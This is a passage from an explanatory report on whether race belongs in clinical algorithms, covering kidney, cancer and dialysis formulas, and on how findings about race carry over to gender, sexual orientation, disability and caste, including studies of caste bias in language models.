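| Recurrence-free patients flagged, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

The cancer came back in 9.5% of white patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of the other groups. A model without race predicts the same risk for everyone with the same recorded facts, so it tends to overestimate risk for white patients and underestimate it for others. Khor and colleagues attribute the difference in recurrence to racism and unequal care rather than biology, and consider including race a stopgap.

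But the two models missed almost the same share of all recurrences, 7.2% and 7.3%. Based on each group's recurrence rate, the model with race caught about nine more cancers among minority patients and missed about ten more among white patients. These numbers are small, so the margins of error are wide. The evidence for Black patients is also mixed. Adding race made the size of their predicted risks more accurate but made the model slightly worse at ranking them by risk, and their overall benefit, on the measure Khor and colleagues used, was slightly higher without race. The study therefore supports the claim that leaving race out can shift a model's mistakes onto minority patients, which is narrower than its conclusion suggests.

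Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, identified one way this happens. They followed 77,836 adults in the American South. Among white participants, those who reported a relative with colorectal cancer had 1.74 times the odds of developing it within ten years. Among Black participants, reporting a relative with the disease made no difference to the odds. Zink and colleagues think the reason is poor records, because Black participants were more likely not to know their family history, and fewer of them reported a case in the family even though their own cancer rate was higher.

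An answer of "no known family history" is less reliable for Black patients, so a model that gives it the same weight for everyone underestimates their risk. Including race lets the model account for this difference. When Zink and colleagues added race, the Black share of the half of patients with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, in a sample that was 69.1% Black. Hanna and colleagues could accept most of this explanation, since it attributes the difference to how institutions treat patients. Asking every patient about family history more carefully would be even better than adding race.

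Adding race can also make a model worse for minority patients if unequal treatment has shaped the outcome it learns to predict. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* examined software that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Doctors decide who is admitted, so if they have sent home too many patients from some group, a model that includes race will learn to predict too few admissions for that group. The paper warns of this kind of underestimate and suggests that race may be more useful for auditing. Cancer registries are less exposed to the problem, although they still depend on someone diagnosing the cancer.

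### Can more information hurt a patient?

The economist Charles Manski and two colleagues, John Mullahy and Atheendar Venkataramani, argued in 2023 that patients of every race do better when doctors take race into account along with everything else they know. The argument is general. Let x be the facts on a patient's chart, r the patient's race, a the choice of treatment and u(a) how well the patient fares under it. Then:

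Σᵣ P(r | x) · maxₐ E[u(a) | x, r] ≥ maxₐ Σᵣ P(r | x) · E[u(a) | x, r]

A doctor who knows patients' race can pick the best treatment for each race separately, while a doctor who doesn't must pick one treatment for everyone with the same chart. Knowing race can't lower the best average outcome a doctor can achieve, because the doctor can still treat everyone alike.

Suppose that 100 patients from group A and 100 from group B have identical charts, and that 4 in group A and 8 in group B have a disease. Treating a sick patient does 19 units of good and treating a healthy one does 1 unit of harm, so treatment is worthwhile above a 5% risk. Without race, each patient's risk looks like 6%, and the doctor treats all 200. The net benefit is 4 × 19 − 96 = −20 for group A and 8 × 19 − 92 = 60 for group B. A doctor who knows race treats only group B, which spares group A the loss of 20 and leaves group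 B's benefit unchanged.

This argument is strong where its assumptions hold, and one of them is that the doctor is choosing for the patient alone. *Predictably unequal* separates such choices, for example whether to take a statin, from what it calls polar predictions, where everybody wants to be at the same end of the scale. The clearest case is the allocation of donated kidneys, where giving one patient higher priority makes another wait longer. The inequality above doesn't determine who should bear that wait.

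This argument assumes that the risk estimates for each race are accurate. The kidney multiplier came from studies with few Black participants and overstated Black patients' kidney function, so doctors who used it made worse decisions despite having more information on paper. Manski and colleagues could fairly reply that this is an objection to a bad estimate, not to using race. But medicine used that estimate for two decades, which is some evidence that the profession checks racial differences poorly once a formula contains them. The argument also leaves out harm outside the consulting room, such as doctors coming to believe that Black bodies work differently, though there is little evidence about how large that effect is.

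The law may treat race in clinical algorithms differently outside the United States. Wójcik (2023), in *Ethnicity in Clinical Algorithms*, argues that a patient in the European Union could make an initial case of direct discrimination if race plays a decisive part in an algorithm, and that a race correction without supporting evidence can amount to discrimination.

If a formula needs more information, race is rarely the best variable to add. Researchers rebuilding a calculator for urinary infections in small children replaced race with how long the fever had lasted and whether the child had had an earlier infection, and the new version was no less accurate. Wójcik describes a similar change for donated kidneys, in which replacing the donor's race with a genetic test gave more accurate results.

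### Where the formulas stand

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a November review by the American health policy research organisation, reports that more and more specialties and institutions are giving up tools that adjust for race. The main tools have got this far:

| Tool | What race used to do | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Raised Black patients' estimates | Race-free since 2021; compulsory for transplant listing since 2022 |
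| Donor kidney score | Rated kidneys from Black donors as likelier to fail | Race-free since October 2024 |
| Lung function | Lowered the result expected of Black patients | Race-neutral equation recommended since 2023 |
| Vaginal birth after a caesarean | Lowered the predicted chance of success for Black and Hispanic women | Race-free version since 2021 |
| Heart disease risk | Raised Black patients' predicted risk | American Heart Association's race-free calculator since 2023 |
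| Urinary infection in small children | Lowered Black children's predicted risk | Race replaced by clinical facts |

A national recommendation does not change what a particular hospital's software calculates. The California Health Care Foundation says progress has been slow because doctors, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers each control part of a tool. Some regions have coordinated the change. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) describes health systems around Philadelphia that together dropped race from their kidney, lung, childbirth and anaemia tools.

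Race will be harder to remove from newer software than from a formula with one visible multiplier. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) showed that machine learning models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so deleting the race column may not keep race out of their predictions.

### Race as an input and race as a check

Much of this debate conflates whether a formula should use a patient's race to make predictions with whether the hospital should record race to check how the formula performs. A hospital can record race without using it in the formula, just as LinkedIn uses such data in its audits but not in its rankings.

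The findings above all depended on data that included race. Khazanchi and colleagues could see that transplants rose among Black candidates, and did not clearly fall among others, because the transplant records included race. Khor and colleagues needed race data to find that a model without race missed more cancers in Hispanic patients.

Repairing past harm also requires records of race, because only candidates whom a hospital has registered as Black can receive corrected waiting time. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, gives the example of a candidate registered as white, whom the hospital would never assess for the correction. Since September 2025, OPTN has required hospitals to have a written procedure for confirming each new candidate's race. Some commenters on the draft rule worried that hospitals would leave out candidates of mixed background.

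However, the federal government stopped collecting race and ethnicity data on several Medicare forms in July 2025, a year before it proposed dropping race from the census. These included the form that clinics complete when a patient starts treatment for kidney failure. Khazanchi and colleagues warned that the change could undo decades of progress in tracking unequal access to transplants, as Nancy Lapid reported for Reuters.

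Medicare rates dialysis centres by comparing their patients' deaths with the number it would expect given those patients' health and circumstances, and that calculation used to include race, taken from the same form. Black Americans on dialysis die at a lower rate than white Americans on dialysis, for reasons researchers still dispute, so a centre with many Black patients had to meet a stricter standard. Suppose 19 patients die at such a centre in a year. If the formula expects 17 deaths with race included and 20 without it, removing race moves the centre from worse than expected to better than expected, even though its care is the same.

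Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big* (2026) describes a simulation that removed race from the calculations, using records from 6,895 dialysis centres between 2017 and 2020. In the simulation, 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients moved into a better category, and about 15% of the centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse one.

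It isn't obvious which set of ratings is fairer. Including race holds centres to the survival rate that Black patients achieve elsewhere, which protects those patients if their own centre gives poor care. Leaving race out avoids marking down centres in poor neighbourhoods, which may have worse results for reasons they can't control. With race still on the form, Medicare could publish ratings calculated both ways, or report death rates for Black and white patients separately. It has not yet made clear how it will calculate the ratings without race.

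## Do the findings about race hold for gender, disability and caste?

The kidney and lung equations that dropped race still use the patient's sex, and few doctors want to remove it. A rule that makes sense for race may make little sense for another identity. Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that fairness researchers seldom check whether a rule carries over. Their papers typically use the variable A for a protected attribute, "e.g., race or gender", and present a method that supposedly works for either.

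Wang, a computer scientist who also led the study of language models standing in for survey participants, gives two examples of the result. One well-known test of language models starts from 16 documented stereotypes, such as that women don't belong in science and that Asians drive badly. To get more sentences, its makers applied every stereotype to every group. The test therefore counts "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, when the usual stereotype is nearly the opposite. Another test looks for differences by age, gender and race in every decision it covers, from approving a loan to going on a date, though most people see nothing wrong with considering gender when they choose whom to date.

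### How racism differs from sexism

American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender. The lender's postcode rule in the earlier example approved four times as many people from one racial group as from the other, but it would approve men and women at about the same rate. For the same reason, an auditor can't estimate gender from an address, and the method that Benthall and Haynes propose, which looks for groups that live apart, would not identify women as a group.

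Measures of prejudice don't always transfer from race to other categories either. A survey scale from 1925 includes whether people would marry a member of another group. Their answer is some evidence of racial prejudice, but a man who would marry a woman may still be sexist.

American law also treats the categories differently. A government that uses race in a decision must show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A rule that uses gender need only be substantially related to an important interest, so a public agency has more freedom to put gender in a formula.

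Wang accepts that one method can work for many groups. Comparing wages works for almost any group, and extending the comparison to disabled people can draw attention to unfairness that others overlook. She asks researchers to justify each use of a method on a new group, which seems a modest demand. Her examples don't show how often careless transfers lead to wrong results, but she cites studies in which hate speech detection software worked better when developers built it for a particular kind of hatred.

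### Gender and software that guesses it

Auditors need to know people's gender for much the same reason they need to know their race. Andrus and Villeneuve mention that Amazon scrapped a CV-screening program that penalised experience with organisations such as Women Who Code, a proxy for gender.

Many systems guess people's gender from their faces, though asking is usually easy. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined 58 papers on such software from leading journals and conferences. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having two values, 72.4% treated it as impossible to change, and 60.3% treated it as based on physical features. Most of the remaining papers did not discuss the point. One research team, puzzled by a photograph labelled female, wrote "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" without considering that the person might be transgender.

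Some of the papers Keyes reviewed proposed using gender-recognition software in toilets and changing rooms to alert staff when someone of the "wrong" gender walked in. Keyes warns that staff might then call the police on a transgender person, which already happens without the software. Other papers proposed billboards that advertise cars to men and dresses to women. Keyes studied what researchers assumed and proposed, not how often working systems harmed anyone. Few such systems existed in 2018.

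Software that sorts people into two genders will misclassify every non-binary person, however good its training data. The Gender Shades audit could not detect this problem because it checked only whether the software chose correctly between two labels. Adding a third label would help with records but less with statistics. Wang estimates that sorting Americans into men and women leaves out 1% to 2% of them, or about 15 people in a sample of 1,000. Researchers may learn more about a group that small from interviews than from error rates.

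Methods for counting people of mixed race don't transfer to non-binary people either. An auditor can reasonably count someone who ticks both "Black" and "Asian" in each group, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman would contradict that person's answer.

People can define their own gender better than software can infer it from a photo. Keyes describes a study that compared Face++'s results with Twitter users' descriptions of themselves. Among users who called themselves things like "wife" or "mom", the software recognised only 82% as female.

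### Identity as something people keep making

Lu, Kay and McKee (2022) argue in *Subverting machines, fluctuating identities* that a single answer on a form may not be enough to capture someone's identity. Drawing on the philosopher Judith Butler, who described gender as something people do, they treat identity as a loop in which people form categories by how they treat one another, use them to decide how to act, and change them by acting. Lu and colleagues call this "autopoiesis", a word biologists coined for the way a living cell continually remakes itself.

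They argue that machine learning breaks the loop because developers fix the categories before training and the people being classified can't challenge them. For example, a system trained on the 1920 census would have kept classifying some Americans as "mulatto" after the census dropped the word.

Lu and colleagues suggest replacing tick boxes with free text in which people describe themselves and one another. From these descriptions, a model would learn how a particular observer is likely to see a particular person. The proposal resembles Hanna and colleagues' distinction between racial identity and observed race. It would also suit gender, since a transgender woman may suffer discrimination as a woman, as a transgender person, or as someone whom others take for a man.

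But an audit needs categories that stay the same long enough for a comparison. Raji and Buolamwini could show that face software had improved because they tested the same groups twice. Someone also has to sort free-text answers before counting them, so the designer's categories would return later. Free text is useful for finding labels that a form lacks, but it is a poor way to measure a gap in approval rates.

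### Sexual orientation

Lu and colleagues imagine an office worker, Bob, who records himself as heterosexual on a workplace survey but looks only for men on a dating app. His employer's insurer wants to treat gay employees fairly, so it builds a system to detect sexual orientation from staff records and browsing histories. The insurer would then have the information Bob had kept from his employer.

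The resulting audit might also be inaccurate. Suppose that 500 of an insurer's 10,000 customers are gay, and that software guesses orientation correctly 90% of the time for gay and straight customers alike. It labels 450 gay customers and 950 straight ones as gay, so most of the people with that label are straight. If the insurer turns down 30% of gay customers and 10% of straight ones, the auditor sees refusal rates of about 16% for customers labeled gay and 10% for those labeled straight. The audit shows a gap of about six points when the true gap is 20, and the insurer has a list that exposes 450 gay customers.

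Real software would probably do worse with photographs. Andrus and Villeneuve give sexuality as an example of something nobody can determine from a face. Trying to do so also encourages the belief that gay people are a distinct physical type. Lu and colleagues cite research on how data scientists reached faulty conclusions by assuming that homosexuality is inborn.

Researchers can measure discrimination based on sexual orientation without recording anyone's orientation. In a study published in 2011, the sociologist András Tilcsik sent pairs of fictitious applications for 1,769 American jobs. One CV in each pair mentioned a gay student organisation and the other a different campus group. Employers responded positively to 7.2% of the applications that mentioned the gay organisation and 11.5% of the others. An auditor could send similar pairs through hiring software. This would miss discrimination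 based on other signs of orientation, but it would put nobody at risk.

An anonymous voluntary survey is a reasonable addition where people trust whoever runs it. In countries that persecute gay people, even an anonymous survey may be too dangerous. People should therefore decide whether their sexual orientation is recorded, as well as what the record contains.

### Disability

American law on race is strictest about treating people differently, but an employer can break disability law by treating everyone the same, because refusing a reasonable adjustment, such as extra time on a test, counts as discrimination. Counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision to stay the same if only the person's group were changed, is therefore a poor guide for disability. Giving a blind applicant exactly the same hiring test as a sighted one may be discriminatory.

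Wang notes that disabled people may also differ from one another more than they resemble one another. Suppose that 65% of applicants without disabilities pass an online hiring test. Of 100 disabled applicants, 80 have conditions that make no difference to the test, and 60 of them pass. Ten use screen readers, which read a page aloud, and none of them pass because the test doesn't work with that software. Ten can't use a mouse quickly, and two of them pass. The overall pass rate for disabled applicants is 62%, so the adverse impact ratio is 0.95 and an auditor sees no warning sign.

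Collecting more detailed labels would expose the problem, but so would trying the test with a screen reader, which requires no information about applicants. Employers still need some disability data, for instance to see whether they promote disabled staff at the same rate as others.

A disability record also goes out of date more often than a racial one. Someone may join a company at 25 without a disability, develop arthritis at 50 and have good and bad months after that. Employees may also hide a condition until they need help with it. Asking for an adjustment usually means revealing information that a prejudiced manager could misuse. Keeping such requests away from the people who decide on hiring and promotion reduces that risk.

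A yes-or-no disability label encourages people to explain a disabled person's low income by the impairment alone, when the cause may be the employer's software. Many disability activists say that barriers disable people, much as Hanna and colleagues say that institutions produce race. The comparison is only partly right, because pain and fatigue can persist even without those barriers. For most purposes, disabled people can define the category by saying what they need, so "What would help you to take this test?" is a better question than "Are you disabled?"

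### Caste

Caste is a system of ranked groups in South Asia. People are born into a caste and usually marry within it. The system has four traditional orders, from Brahmins at the top to Shudras, and thousands of smaller groups called *jati*. Dalits, whom others once treated as untouchable, rank below all four orders. India's government uses the legal categories of Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes for its quotas in jobs and education. Everyone else belongs to the "general" castes.

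A Brahmin and a Dalit engineer would both tick "Asian" on an American form. An audit by race or skin tone would therefore miss caste discrimination, which California's civil rights agency alleged in a 2020 lawsuit against Cisco. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, counted 138 papers from two years of a leading fairness conference and found only one that dealt substantially with a non-Western setting. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indians, and concluded that adjusting a model is not enough to make it fair in India. Half of India's population had no internet access, so the data described mostly middle-class men.

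In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models stereotype people whose identity is implied rather than stated. A question might mention that Person A wears a janeu, the sacred thread associated with Brahmins, and then ask which of two people did something discreditable. When the text gives no evidence of who did it, the right answer is "unknown". The bias score is the share of answers that fit the stereotype minus the share that contradict it. A model that gives 60 answers that fit the stereotype, 10 that contradict it and 30 that say "unknown" scores 0.5.

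Vedula and colleagues tested eight models with downloadable weights, using a score where lower is better. The models averaged 0.60 on caste, the highest score of any category, and 0.43 on wealth and poverty. Gender scored lowest. Adding five worked examples to the prompt cut the scores for gender, region and religion to 0.02 or less, but caste still scored 0.23. Small commercial models did better, though Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 on caste without such examples. The study did not test the strongest models. Only ten people in India checked the caste clues, and the caste questions came from a different collection, so some of the gap between caste and the other categories may be due to the questions.

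They had also planned to include race, but people did not agree closely enough on which race a clue such as blue eyes indicated. The method worked for caste but not for race because races, unlike castes and religions, mostly don't have customs that outsiders can name.

For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. When asked to mention caste, the model heavily over-represented the general castes, by 57 percentage points in stories about deaths in Uttar Pradesh. Asking for "another" or "a different" story reduced the bias in some states and overcorrected it in others.

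The model also wrote about far more marriages between castes than actually happen, roughly as many as if it had chosen the bride's and groom's castes separately. For example, if 30% of people are in one group, 50% in a second and 20% in a third, random pairing makes 62% of marriages mixed. The stories contained caste labels but left out the rule of marrying within one's caste, which does most to keep castes apart. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but *AMBEDKAR* (2025) found a skew towards Brahmins and Banias, a trading caste, in the newer DeepSeek V3.

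While the US government proposes to stop counting race, India is about to count every caste for the first time since 1931, with the main count in 2027 (Kumar, 2026, *Caste returns to census after 1931*). Census workers will write down whatever people answer instead of using a list, which is close to the free text that Lu and colleagues recommend. In *Census 2027*, Ranjan (2026) quotes Pronab Sen, a former chief statistician, who says that officials could not sort the answers to a 2011 survey that used the same approach. Sen counts more than 4 million castes and sub-castes, while Seth and colleagues put the number at over 3,000. Different spellings and local names probably explain much of the difference.

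Sen would offer only the three legal categories and "others". That would be easy to tabulate, but it would hide differences within each category, such as those between richer and poorer Dalit groups. A list of castes with space to write in a missing one seems better. The government can't leave the definition entirely to individuals, because quota places depend on it, but people from the lowest-ranked castes should help decide which groups the list merges. The form also asks for identity and passport numbers, so a leak could reveal the caste of identifiable people.

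| Finding about race | Gender | Sexual orientation | Disability | Caste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other data can reveal a missing label | Transfers | Transfers | Transfers in part; many conditions leave no trace | Transfers |
| Auditors can estimate the label from surname and address | Does not transfer; first names work better | Does not transfer | Does not transfer | Untested; surnames may help |
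| Audits need a record of each person's group | Transfers | Often does not; paired applications are safer | Transfers in part; testing for barriers needs no record | Transfers |
| Labels can make a group look natural | Transfers | Transfers | Transfers | Transfers |
| People should choose their own label | Transfers | Transfers, and they should be free to have none | Transfers in part; needs matter more than labels | Transfers in part; quotas require an official list |
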